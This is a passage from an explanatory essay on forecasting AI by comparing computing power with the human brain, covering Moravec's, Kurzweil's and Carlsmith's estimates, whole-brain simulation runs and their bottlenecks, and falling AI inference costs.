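Végh asked whether a computer could reproduce the activity of a whole brain, neuron by neuron. Most forecasters who used the brain as a yardstick instead asked how much computing power a machine would need to do the brain's tasks by any method. That could take far less computing power, because a program may reach the same result without copying every cell.

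Forecasters chose the brain as their benchmark because it was the only known system with general intelligence, and because it works in real time. A listener, for example, has to understand a sentence about as fast as the speaker says it. The choice also simplified the arithmetic, because human brains aren't getting faster and the requirement in the crossing formula therefore stays fixed.

### Scaling up from the retina

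Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took up the question in the early 1970s, when his computer was far too slow to do even simple stereo vision in real time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that this put him at odds with the prevailing view, shared by his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, that existing computers were fast enough and the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs.

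In 1974, Moravec wrote up his first estimate, about 10^12 operations per second, which he reached by comparing switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that speed in about ten years by linking a million of Intel's new single-chip computers, but no such project followed.

His better-known estimate, which Moravec (1998) set out in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each carries signals about one patch of the image, such as an edge or a movement. Moravec knew from his work on robot vision that a program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina handles about ten images a second, so its work is worth

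10^6 fibres × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

By Moravec's reckoning the brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which makes the whole brain worth 10^14 instructions per second.

The scaling step is largely a matter of judgement. In the 1980s Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons, which gave 10^13. He later switched to volume because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

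Moravec used chess as a rough check on his estimate. He rated Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as equal to a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec had no independent evidence for that fraction, so the comparison supports his estimate only weakly.

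In 1998 the largest supercomputers were within a factor of 100 of Moravec's figure, and he expected their successors ten years later to be more than fast enough. He doubted that anyone would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do. His main forecast was therefore that cheap computers would reach 10^14 instructions per second before 2030.

### Counting connections

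Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who worked on speech recognition, counted the connections between neurons instead. Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, an essay from 2001, multiplied

10^11 neurons × 1,000 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

He then extrapolated the computing speed that $1,000 buys. According to his data, it had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2001, and he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking.

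The table compares both men's dates with the record. The supercomputer dates come from HPL scores on the TOP500 list, although an FP64 operation is not quite the same unit as Moravec's instruction or Kurzweil's calculation. The prices come from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), which lists NVIDIA's V100 chip at up to 10^14 FLOP/s for about $10,000.

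| Forecast | Speed required | Date given | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, supercomputer | 10^14 | About 2008 | The No. 1 machine passed it in 2005 |
| Moravec, home computer | 10^14 | Before 2030 | One $10,000 chip reached it by 2020 |
| Kurzweil, supercomputer | 2 × 10^16 | 2010 | The No. 1 machine passed it in 2013 |
| Kurzweil, $1,000 of computing | 2 × 10^16 | About 2023 | In 2020, $1,000 bought about 10^13 |

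Moravec's forecast for cheap computers held up well, since it needed the price of computing to fall only tenfold in the decade after 2020, or about 1.26-fold a year. Kurzweil's date for supercomputers was three years early, but his date for $1,000 machines was much further off. In 2020, $1,000 bought 2,000 times too little computing power, so prices would have had to fall nearly 13-fold a year to meet his 2023 date.

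Kurzweil argued that even an error of several orders of magnitude in his estimate of the brain's computing power would move the dates by relatively few years. That holds if speed doubles every year, because a tenfold error then moves them by 3.3 years. At the 1.38-fold yearly growth of the No. 1 supercomputer since 2021, the same error moves them by seven years.

Some critics thought the error was much larger than tenfold. The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2015) objected that Kurzweil had relied on old neuroscience, and that later experiments had shown that the branches connecting neurons process information themselves and that neurons can learn without firing. Dettmers estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^21 FLOP/s, 50,000 times Kurzweil's figure. That would delay the date by about 16 years if speed doubled every year and by 34 years at the recent growth rate.

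Kurzweil had already allowed for a higher figure for a machine that had to copy more of the biology. In the appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he lowered his estimate for reproducing what the brain's regions do to 10^16 but gave 10^19 for simulating the important behaviour of every neuron and connection.

### How Carlsmith estimated the requirement

Joe Carlsmith wrote the most thorough study of the question for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to forecast advanced AI. He consulted more than 30 experts and looked for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough, though not necessarily the minimum, for any mental task a human brain can do. He compares this to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by counting those in an existing one. That many would be enough, but a better design might use fewer.

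He used four methods:

- The mechanistic method counts the signals in the brain and estimates how much arithmetic each one needs.
- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do and scales up, as Moravec did.
- The limit method uses physics to calculate the most computing that the brain's energy supply could support.
- The communication method compares how fast information moves in the brain and in computers.

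Carlsmith put most weight on the mechanistic method. It begins with synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another.

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^11 | 10^11 |
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spikes through synapses per second, whole brain | 10^13 | 10^15 |
| Operations per spike | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s, whole brain | 10^13 | 10^17 |

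Carlsmith's estimate differs most from Kurzweil's in its firing rate. Kurzweil assumed that every connection calculates 200 times a second, while Carlsmith uses a much lower rate, mainly because the brain's energy supply is limited. He cites one estimate that an average of only 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

The low figure of one operation per spike is for a model in which each spike adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith thinks 8 bits of precision would be enough, since most estimates he found put the information in a synapse's strength at about 5 bits or fewer. The high figure of 100 covers a published estimate of 40 operations for modeling how the signal rises and fades, plus a margin for other complications.

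A brain model also has to calculate when each neuron fires. The simplest calculation, updated every 10 milliseconds, takes about 100 FLOP/s per neuron. A detailed one that tracks the flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane, updated every 0.1 milliseconds, takes about a million. For 10^11 neurons, the total is again 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's best guess is that learning fits within the same range. He expects the brain's non-neuronal cells and chemical signals that spread through the tissue to add little, because they are mostly slower or less precise than spikes.

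The count could be far too low. A program that updated every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s at one operation per update. In 2020, researchers trained a neural network to imitate a detailed model of a single neuron, and the network took about 10^10 FLOP/s. The same rate for every neuron in the brain would total about 10^21 FLOP/s.

The synapse-based estimate could also be far too high. Carlsmith illustrates this by applying the same reasoning to a computer chip, the V100, which has 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might assume one operation per transistor per cycle and estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, 200,000 times what it can do. Counting individual synapses may similarly overestimate the brain's computation, especially if large groups of neurons carry the same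 information.

### What the other methods add

The functional method gives very different answers depending on the model of the retina. Moravec's retina figure gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain, depending on whether it is scaled up by neuron count, synapse count or a measure in between. But the retina does more than detect edges and movement. For example, it also anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light. Newer neural networks that predict the retina's output need an estimated 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up that estimate in the same way gives 10^16 to 10^20 for the brain.

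Carlsmith gives these higher numbers little weight because the networks may be much larger than necessary. One network does about twice as much arithmetic per second on a small black-and-white patch as an image classifier does on larger colour pictures. His own estimate from image classifiers runs from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17, but it depends on guesses about how much of the brain does comparable work.

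The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so the brain, which uses roughly 20 watts, could erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. An ordinary 8-bit operation erases at least 8 bits, so a computer using the same power could perform at most about 10^21 FLOP/s. This limit doesn't strictly apply to the brain, because a system can in theory compute while erasing very few bits. Several of the physicists and engineers Carlsmith consulted nevertheless thought that matching the brain would take far less than 10^21 FLOP/s.

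For the communication method, Carlsmith's summary for Open Philanthropy gives two rough calculations that he did not check. In the first, the V100's ability to move data is at least comparable to the brain's, which suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less. The second treats each spike through a synapse as one step in a search through a network. Supercomputers have 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each such step per second, which gives an estimate of 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain.

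Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10 percent chance of needing more than 10^21. These are personal judgements, and he acknowledges that his choice of experts may have favoured low numbers. Neuroscience also gives little reason for confidence. Researchers have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

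### The estimate on today's hardware

One of the GB200 chips in the Kimi K2.6 example peaks at about 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 8-bit precision, five times Carlsmith's central figure. At the same precision, Colossus 2 peaks at roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

| FLOP/s needed for one brain | GB200 chips per copy | Copies on Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.002 | 300 million |
| 10^15 | 0.2 | 3 million |
| 10^17 | 20 | 30,000 |
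| 10^21 | 200,000 | 3 |

These figures count only arithmetic. Carlsmith assumed that a computer would have enough memory, and could move data fast enough, to keep its arithmetic circuits busy, so he warned that his estimates can't show whether any particular machine would be sufficient.

By a rough calculation, matching the brain would take far more chips for memory than for arithmetic. Moravec allowed one byte of memory per synapse, so 10^14 synapses would take up 100 terabytes. A GB200 chip has 186 GB of fast memory, so storing them would take about 540 chips, although a fifth of one chip could do the arithmetic. If 10^14 spikes arrived each second and the computer had to read one byte for each, the reading alone would use the memory bandwidth of 12 or 13 chips.

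An AI system may not need that much memory to be useful. Kimi K2.6 has about 10^12 weights, a hundredth of the lowest estimate of the brain's synapse count. It needs less than 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s to write to one user, about a two-hundredth of Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15. The model doesn't do everything a brain does, so this comparison can't test his estimate, but it shows that some tasks that once required a person take far less computing than that.

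### Why a fast enough machine did not settle the date

The first petaflop/s supercomputer reached Carlsmith's central figure in 2008, but nobody then could have written a program that gave it human abilities. Neither Moravec nor Kurzweil had expected hardware to be enough. Kurzweil called it "necessary but not sufficient". AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* records his separate forecast that by 2029 a machine would pass a Turing test, which requires conversing well enough to seem human. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec predicted that robots with 10^14 instructions per second would start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, about two decades after he expected the hardware to be cheap.

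Moravec thought hardware determined how fast AI advanced. The computers available to most AI researchers stayed at about a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, while computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful. When AI researchers' machines improved in the 1990s, programs began to read printed text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. This is good evidence that slow machines had held the field back, but it doesn't show how long researchers would need to find the right programs once the machines were fast enough.

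In machine learning, much of the work of creating the software is computing. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image classifier that takes about 10^10 operations to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. A forecast based only on the speed needed to run a model therefore leaves out most of the computing needed to create it.

This is why later forecasts moved to training. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used brain estimates such as his to forecast when developers could train various kinds of AI system. Training requirements are measured in total operations instead of operations per second. For example, a person who learns for 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 10^24 operations. Colossus 2 could do that many in under six minutes at its peak 8-bit speed. But current training methods need far more examples than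 a person does, so a forecaster has to guess how much extra computing they require, and an error in that guess can matter more than any error in the brain estimate.

### Running cost and the number of copies

Each animal has to learn for itself, but a developer can train a model once and copy the result. Moravec anticipated this in 1998, when he expected large computers at a factory to train a robot's programs, which the makers would then copy into many robots with much smaller computers. The computing power needed to run a model still determines how many copies can work at once and how fast.

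Running many copies of a network also makes the memory requirement easier to meet, because the copies can share a single set of weights, as the users in a batch do. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay *Brain Efficiency*, one commenter argues that the real obstacle is missing knowledge of algorithms, because 1,000 graphics chips are already roughly powerful enough to run 1,000 copies of one brain-sized network. By the same reasoning, the 540 chips needed to store 10^14 synapses have enough peak arithmetic for about 2,700 copies at 10^15 FLOP/s each. But if every copy had to read its own 100 terabytes per second, memory bandwidth would limit the same chips to about 43 copies.

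According to the comment, each copy would use about a kilowatt of power, 100 times as much as a brain. It argues that this would hardly matter commercially, because human workers cost 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the energy they use.

Extra chips would do less to speed up each copy. A GB200 can do five times as much arithmetic per second as Carlsmith's central figure requires, so one copy could in principle think faster than a person if its memory chips delivered data quickly enough. But each step of its thinking would still depend on the one before, so adding racks would increase its speed far less than proportionally, as with Kimi K2.6.

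## How close are supercomputers to simulating a brain in real time?

Simulating a whole brain is a useful test of the projection method. Since 2005, researchers have run networks with about as many neurons as a human brain and measured how long the runs took. Some also published the year they expected to reach real time, so anyone can now check those forecasts against the results.

The newest of these runs took place on LineShine. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of the machine's 22,680 nodes. The neurons were very simple, however, and the paper does not give the number of seconds of brain activity simulated, so it is unknown how close the run came to real time.

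### The 2008 timetable

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, written after a 2007 workshop in Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out a detailed early timetable for scanning a particular brain and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. Nobody knew how much detail this would take, so they listed eleven levels, from a few information-processing modules up to quantum interactions between molecules. For most levels, they multiplied the number of parts in a human brain by the operations each part needs per time step and by the number of steps per second. They then extended the trends in computing to estimate the year when enough computing power would be affordable.

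| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s for real time | Year, supercomputer | Year, ordinary computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4. Spiking network | Firing of each neuron, state of each synapse | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages and currents in each small section of a neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
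| 6. Metabolome | Also the concentrations of signalling chemicals | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7. Proteome | Also proteins and gene activity | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 |
| 10. Single molecules | Position of every molecule | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

Most workshop participants expected an emulation to need somewhere between levels 4 and 6. The computing requirements for those levels span seven orders of magnitude, but the dates in the supercomputer column span only 25 years, because Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that computing power per dollar would grow tenfold every 3.7 years.

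The roadmap's spiking-network date is the first that matters for a working simulation, and it was three years too early. The roadmap predicted 10^18 FLOP/s in 2019, but Frontier passed that speed in June 2022. The forecast looks worse when price is included. The roadmap labels its supercomputer dates as the years for a $1 million budget, but its formula gives those dates only for a machine costing about $100 million. The first American exascale machines cost about $600 million each, and for that price the formula gives 2016, six years too early.

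The figure of 10^18 is also uncertain, because the entries in that row (10^15 connections, 10 operations each and 1,000 steps a second) multiply to 10^19. Correcting it would move the date to about 2023.

Simulating a brain in real time at the next level, electrophysiology, would require a computer about 4,500 times as fast as LineShine. The leading machine would reach that speed in about 2041 at the growth rate of 1993 to 2021, or in about 2053 at the slower rate since then. The roadmap's date is 2033.

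### What the runs achieved

Exascale computers alone did not produce a real-time simulation of a spiking brain. The table lists some of the largest runs, plus two smaller ones from 2006 and 2007 that the roadmap describes. A dash means no figure is given here for that run.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | How the run models neurons | Machine | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | Almost 10^15 | Spiking, no learning | 27 processors | 4.3 million |
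| Cortex model, 2006 | 22 million | 11 billion | Six sections per neuron | IBM Blue Gene | 5,942 |
| Cortex model, 2007 | 8 million | 50 billion | Simple, with learning | 4,096 Blue Gene processors | 10 |
| IBM, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.87 trillion | One section per neuron, with learning | 147,456 processors | — |
| IBM, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | Digital neurons of a planned chip | 1.57 million cores | 1,542 |
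| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | Simple, wired at random | 82,944 processors | 2,400 |
| Macaque vision model, 2025 | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | Simple | 32 graphics chips | 15 |
| Random network, 2025 | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | Simple | 1,024 graphics chips | — |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Detailed biophysical | 145,728 nodes | — |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Simple, no learning | 18,432 LineShine nodes | — |

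The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich finished the first of these runs in October 2005. His note *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* reports that simulating one second of activity took 50 days. The run was possible on 27 processors only because the program recomputed each neuron's connections whenever it needed them instead of storing the synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this made the model poorly suited to emulation. acamedia.info's *Large brain simulations* describes the model as a simpler version of an existing one, with the same anatomy but without plasticity, the changes in synapses that underlie learning.

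IBM's 2009 simulation was smaller, but it included learning at every synapse. Ananthanarayanan (2009) reported that it exceeded the scale of a cat's cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Berkeley Lab's *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* calls it "near real-time", which could describe a wide range of speeds.

In 2012 IBM simulated a human-scale number of synapses, but its program modelled the digital neurons of TrueNorth, a brain-inspired chip the company was designing. An earlier run of the same program simulated 65 billion neurons on 262,144 cores and ran 388 times slower than real time. The larger run used six times as many cores to simulate about eight times as many neurons, and ran four times slower than the earlier one.

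The K computer in Japan needed 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity in a network about 1 percent of the size of the brain. According to Gizmodo, its operators connected the synapses at random because they wanted to test the machine's capacity rather than reproduce real brain activity.

Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, ran both of the graphics-chip networks. The first models one square millimetre of each of 32 vision-related areas in a macaque's cortex. The second is a random network for testing scaling, which they simulated on up to 1,024 chips. Their results for thousands of chips are estimates, based on runs in which four chips each built their share of a larger network without simulating any activity. They calculate that JUPITER, a European exascale machine, could hold about 20 billion neurons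 and 10^14 synapses, roughly the scale of the human cortex.

The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku has the most realistic neurons of the recent runs. The Allen Institute's announcement describes 86 interconnected regions (Dueweke, 2025). The added detail takes much more computing power per neuron. CerebroSim simulated about 9,600 times as many neurons on hardware with about five times the peak speed.

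Dividing a run's number of synapses by its real-time factor gives a rough estimate of how many synapses the machine could have simulated in real time, which makes runs of different sizes easier to compare. The result is 230 million for Izhikevich's cluster, 4.3 billion for the K computer and 89 billion for IBM's 2012 run. Simulating a human brain with 100 trillion synapses in real time would take about 1,100 times the IBM figure. The estimate ignores how detailed the neurons are and how often they fire, so it can easily be wrong by a factor of several.

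### The dates that Izhikevich and IBM gave

TCU 360's *Researcher imitates real brain activity*, a report on a later lecture by Izhikevich, says he and his colleagues thought they might run a human-sized model in real time by 2016, on just under a million processors. Judging by his own run, real time would have taken 27 × 4.3 million processors of the 2005 kind, or about 117 million. To do it with a million, each processor had to become almost 120 times as fast in 11 years, about 1.5-fold a year, and the work had to divide perfectly among them.

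IBM's estimate was similar. According to Berkeley Lab's account of the 2009 run, simulating the human cortex in real time would need more than an exaflop/s, 1,000 times what the fastest machines could then do. Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* reports that IBM expected to need 880,000 processors and hoped to have them by 2019. A 1,000-fold increase in ten years means doubling every year, the same pace needed to reach exascale by 2018, a target that was missed.

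Neither predicted date was correct. Supercomputers reached the required arithmetic speed in 2022, three years after the date IBM projected, but the largest simulations since then show that arithmetic was only part of the problem.

### Memory and communication

CerebroSim sustained 24.44 petaflop/s, about 1 percent of the 2.2 exaflop/s combined peak of the nodes it used. That is close to LineShine's percentage of peak on the memory-bound HPCG benchmark. The mouse simulation on Fugaku ran at an estimated 7.31 petaflop/s, less than 2 percent of Fugaku's HPL score.

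The low percentage comes from the way a simulator works. At each step, every processor does four things in turn:

1. It updates the voltage of each of its own neurons.
2. It collects the spikes that those neurons have just fired.
3. It sends the spikes to the processors that hold the receiving neurons.
4. It looks up each arriving spike's synapses and adds their effect to the receiving neurons.

The first step requires little arithmetic for simple neurons. In the last step, the processor fetches data from scattered places in memory and performs little more than one addition on each item, so it spends most of its time waiting for data.

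Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap gives a formula for the computation this kind of simulation needs. For each second of brain activity, it multiplies the number of neurons by the number of time steps, and the number of synapses by the average firing rate. It then multiplies each result by the floating-point operations needed per update or spike delivery, and adds the two. With 86 billion neurons, 10^14 synapses, steps of 0.1 milliseconds and one spike per neuron per second, this comes to 8.6 × 10^14 neuron updates and 10^14 spike deliveries. At ten operations each, the total is about 10^16 FLOP/s. The roadmap's table gives 10^18 because it updates every synapse at every step.

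These two figures roughly bound CerebroSim's speed. At 24.44 petaflop/s, a model needing 10^18 operations per simulated second would run 41 times slower than real time, and one needing 10^16 would run faster than real time. The lower figure leaves out the random background input the model must also generate, so CerebroSim probably runs well below real-time speed.

The network between nodes is a second obstacle. Feng and colleagues found that the average message carries 357 bytes, while network links usually need messages of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes to approach full speed. Sent one at a time, such messages would use about 4 percent of a link's capacity. Each of the program's processes sends spikes to an average of about 19,000 others.

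Feng and colleagues sped up their simulation by using the time a spike takes to travel along a nerve fibre. This delay averages 76 simulation steps in their model, so most messages aren't urgent. Their program sends the urgent spikes first, then bundles the rest and delivers them while the processors are calculating. This made the whole simulation 59 to 262 percent faster than one that used standard communication routines.

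The third obstacle is memory. The K computer's program used 24 bytes per synapse. At that rate, 100 trillion synapses would need 2.4 petabytes, twice the fast memory on the nodes CerebroSim used. Older programs also stored an index entry on each processor for neurons that had no connections there, so this overhead grew with the size of the whole network. R&D World's *Researchers Find Algorithm for Large-Scale Brain Simulations* (2018) reports that, with the older method, machines 10 to 100 times faster would have allowed only slightly larger networks. CerebroSim keeps only the index entries it needs and, like Izhikevich's program, regenerates the synapses from random numbers when a spike arrives. Together, these changes cut memory use to 22 percent of the original in a test on a small part of the brain.

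A larger machine would speed up the simulation, but not indefinitely. Going from 4,608 to 18,432 nodes made the whole-brain run about 3.8 times as fast, close to the ideal of four. But for a half-sized brain, doubling the nodes from 9,216 to 18,432 made the run only about 1.5 times as fast, because the nodes no longer had enough calculation to do while communication took place. The whole brain would reach the same point at about 37,000 nodes.

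*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion for the field as a whole. It names memory capacity and the bandwidth of the links between processors, not raw processing power, as the main hardware limits on simulations of mammal brains. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom had expected raw computing power and money for scanning to be the two factors most likely to hold back large simulations.

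### Small circuits already run faster than real time

Small networks avoid most of these problems. The standard test is a 2014 model of the tissue beneath one square millimetre of cortical surface, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025) trace its history in *Constructive community race*. When the model first appeared, simulating one second of its activity took several minutes.

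| Year | Hardware | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 20 |
| 2018 | 12 nodes with ordinary processors | 2.5 |
| 2018 | One graphics chip | 1.8 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker | 1.0 |
| 2022 | Two nodes with ordinary processors | 0.53 |
| 2023 | One graphics chip | 0.27 |
| 2023 | 35 boards of reconfigurable chips | 0.05 |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore chips | 0.044 |

Better software on the same hardware took SpiNNaker, the machine in Végh's example, from 20 times slower than real time to real time in a year. Senk and colleagues accept a result only if the statistics of the simulated spikes match reference data, because a less accurate simulation needs less computing.

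In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) set that year's record by simulating the whole circuit 22.7 times faster than real time on four Graphcore chips. Like Cerebras, Graphcore builds memory into the processor, and data there can be accessed equally quickly in any order. Updating the neurons took the smallest share of the running time.

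Each 0.1-millisecond step took about 4.4 microseconds. On LineShine, a message takes about 1.07 microseconds to make one hop between nodes, so a program at that speed would have time for only four hops per step. Adding a second set of four chips slowed the simulation to 15.6 times real-time speed, because the extra communication took more time than the additional cores saved.

The human brain has about as many synapses as 330,000 of these circuits, which would occupy 1.3 million chips. If the circuits were independent, those chips could run all of them at 22.7 times real time. Real patches of cortex exchange spikes, so the estimate is only a lower limit on the hardware. However, connections between distant areas have longer delays, which gives a program more time to send those spikes.

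Real time is also too slow for some research. Schöfmann and colleagues note that studying long-term learning requires simulating hours or days of activity, and that modellers would like to run 100 times faster than real time. One simulated day takes about two weeks at the macaque model's 15-fold slowdown and more than four years at IBM's 1,542-fold slowdown.

### The missing data

In *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends*, Igarashi (2025) combines the trend in supercomputer performance with trends in classifying cell types, mapping the connections between neurons, and recording the activity of many neurons at once. He estimates that a cellular-level simulation of the whole mouse brain could be possible around 2034 and of the marmoset brain around 2044, with the human brain probably later. The 2008 roadmap was much more optimistic. It put the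 mouse 11 years ahead of the human, which implies 2022 for the mouse, even for an electrophysiological model.

CerebroSim reached the neuron count of a human brain eight years before the date Igarashi gives for simulating a mouse brain, but it shows that neuron count is a poor measure of realism. The program divides the brain into about 20,000 small blocks. It estimates the number of neurons in each block from MRI scans, and the connections between blocks from scans that track water moving along nerve fibres. It draws the strength and delay of individual synapses from bell-shaped distributions. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because too little evidence exists to set its parameters across the whole brain.

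Zanichelli and colleagues use the word "emulation" only for a model that reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. They illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. Similarly, a network with random synapses may fire in a realistic rhythm without containing any of the memories or skills of a particular brain.

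Measuring those synapses is much harder than simulating them. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet simultaneously recorded every spike from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain. Since 2008, the number of neurons recorded and the sampling speed have together improved about 100-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. Researchers can now record roughly a million cortical neurons in a mouse, out of about 70 million neurons in its whole brain. If the number of neurons recorded alone grew at that rate, reaching the whole mouse brain would take about 16 years.

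Wiring maps are advancing faster, but they are expensive. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the worm *C. elegans* to about $100 for larval zebrafish. For a mouse brain, Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, of $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for people to correct the automatic tracing. The low end of the correction estimate is $100 per neuron, and at that price correcting a human brain map would cost $8.6 trillion. Mapping costs would therefore have to fall much further, however fast supercomputers improve.

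Better data would also make the simulation harder to run. A program can regenerate synapses from random numbers only because they are random and never change. A simulation with measured wiring would have to store its synapses, and one that learns would have to store each synapse's strength as it changes. At the K computer's 24 bytes per synapse, the full 2.4 petabytes would have to be in memory, and processors would have to write to it as well as read from it.

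The missing data also leave the speed requirement unsettled. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s doesn't cover an emulation, which has to copy the brain's mechanism, and Zanichelli and colleagues say it is unresolved which biological details a faithful copy needs. They propose settling this first in worms, zebrafish larvae and fruit flies, where researchers can measure structure and activity in the same animal. If a faithful copy has to model electrophysiology instead of a spiking network, the requirement rises 10,000-fold. That would delay a real-time human emulation by about 16 years if the fastest supercomputer improves at its long-run rate, or about 29 years at its rate since 2021.

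## Are AI's needs growing faster than the machines that serve them?

The computing needed for a brain simulation changes only when researchers revise how much biology to include, but commercial AI's needs change every few months. The computing needed for a fixed task, such as answering science questions as well as GPT-4 did in 2023, keeps falling, while the total used by the newest models and all their users keeps rising. In the crossing formula, falling needs bring the date forward, and rising needs can postpone it indefinitely.

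### The falling price of a fixed result

The best evidence for the falling trend comes from prices. Epoch AI used leading models' results on six benchmarks over three years to measure how quickly the price of reaching each performance milestone fell. The decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone. For example, the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest declines came in the last year of the data, so Epoch AI was less sure they would continue.

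That 2025 study compared prices per million tokens, which can mislead. A reasoning model writes many intermediate steps before it answers, so it may be cheap per token but expensive per question. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, instead measured the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that this cost fell 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, and that it fell faster in mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than in games (7- to 10-fold).

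In one of Roodman and Bye's examples, an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025 cost about 30 cents per question to score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model reached the same score for about 0.04 cents per question. The price of a given level of ability falls more slowly over time, by 66 percent a quarter at first and 32 percent a quarter two years later, which is still a 4.7-fold drop per year. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

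How soon an application becomes affordable depends heavily on these rates. Suppose a real-time tutor runs on today's best model but costs 100 times too much per lesson. It would become affordable in 1.8 years if the cost fell 13-fold a year, or in 3 years if it fell 4.7-fold a year. If only the chips improved, at the Epoch AI figure of 1.49 times more performance per dollar each year, it would take 11.5 years.

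Price is only a proxy for computing, however. Dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves a factor of almost 9 a year that better chips don't explain. Smaller models that do the same work and better serving software probably account for much of it, but profit margins also affect the price. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that investors have let AI companies sell at a loss, so subsidies may explain part of the decline. None of these studies measured speed, and an operator can cut its price by putting more users in each batch, which slows every answer.

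Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices halved every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, but showed no clear trend for flagship models. Reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much per token as other models. Customers satisfied with last year's ability therefore pay much less per token each year, but those who always want the newest model may not.

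### Training for the same ability, and for more

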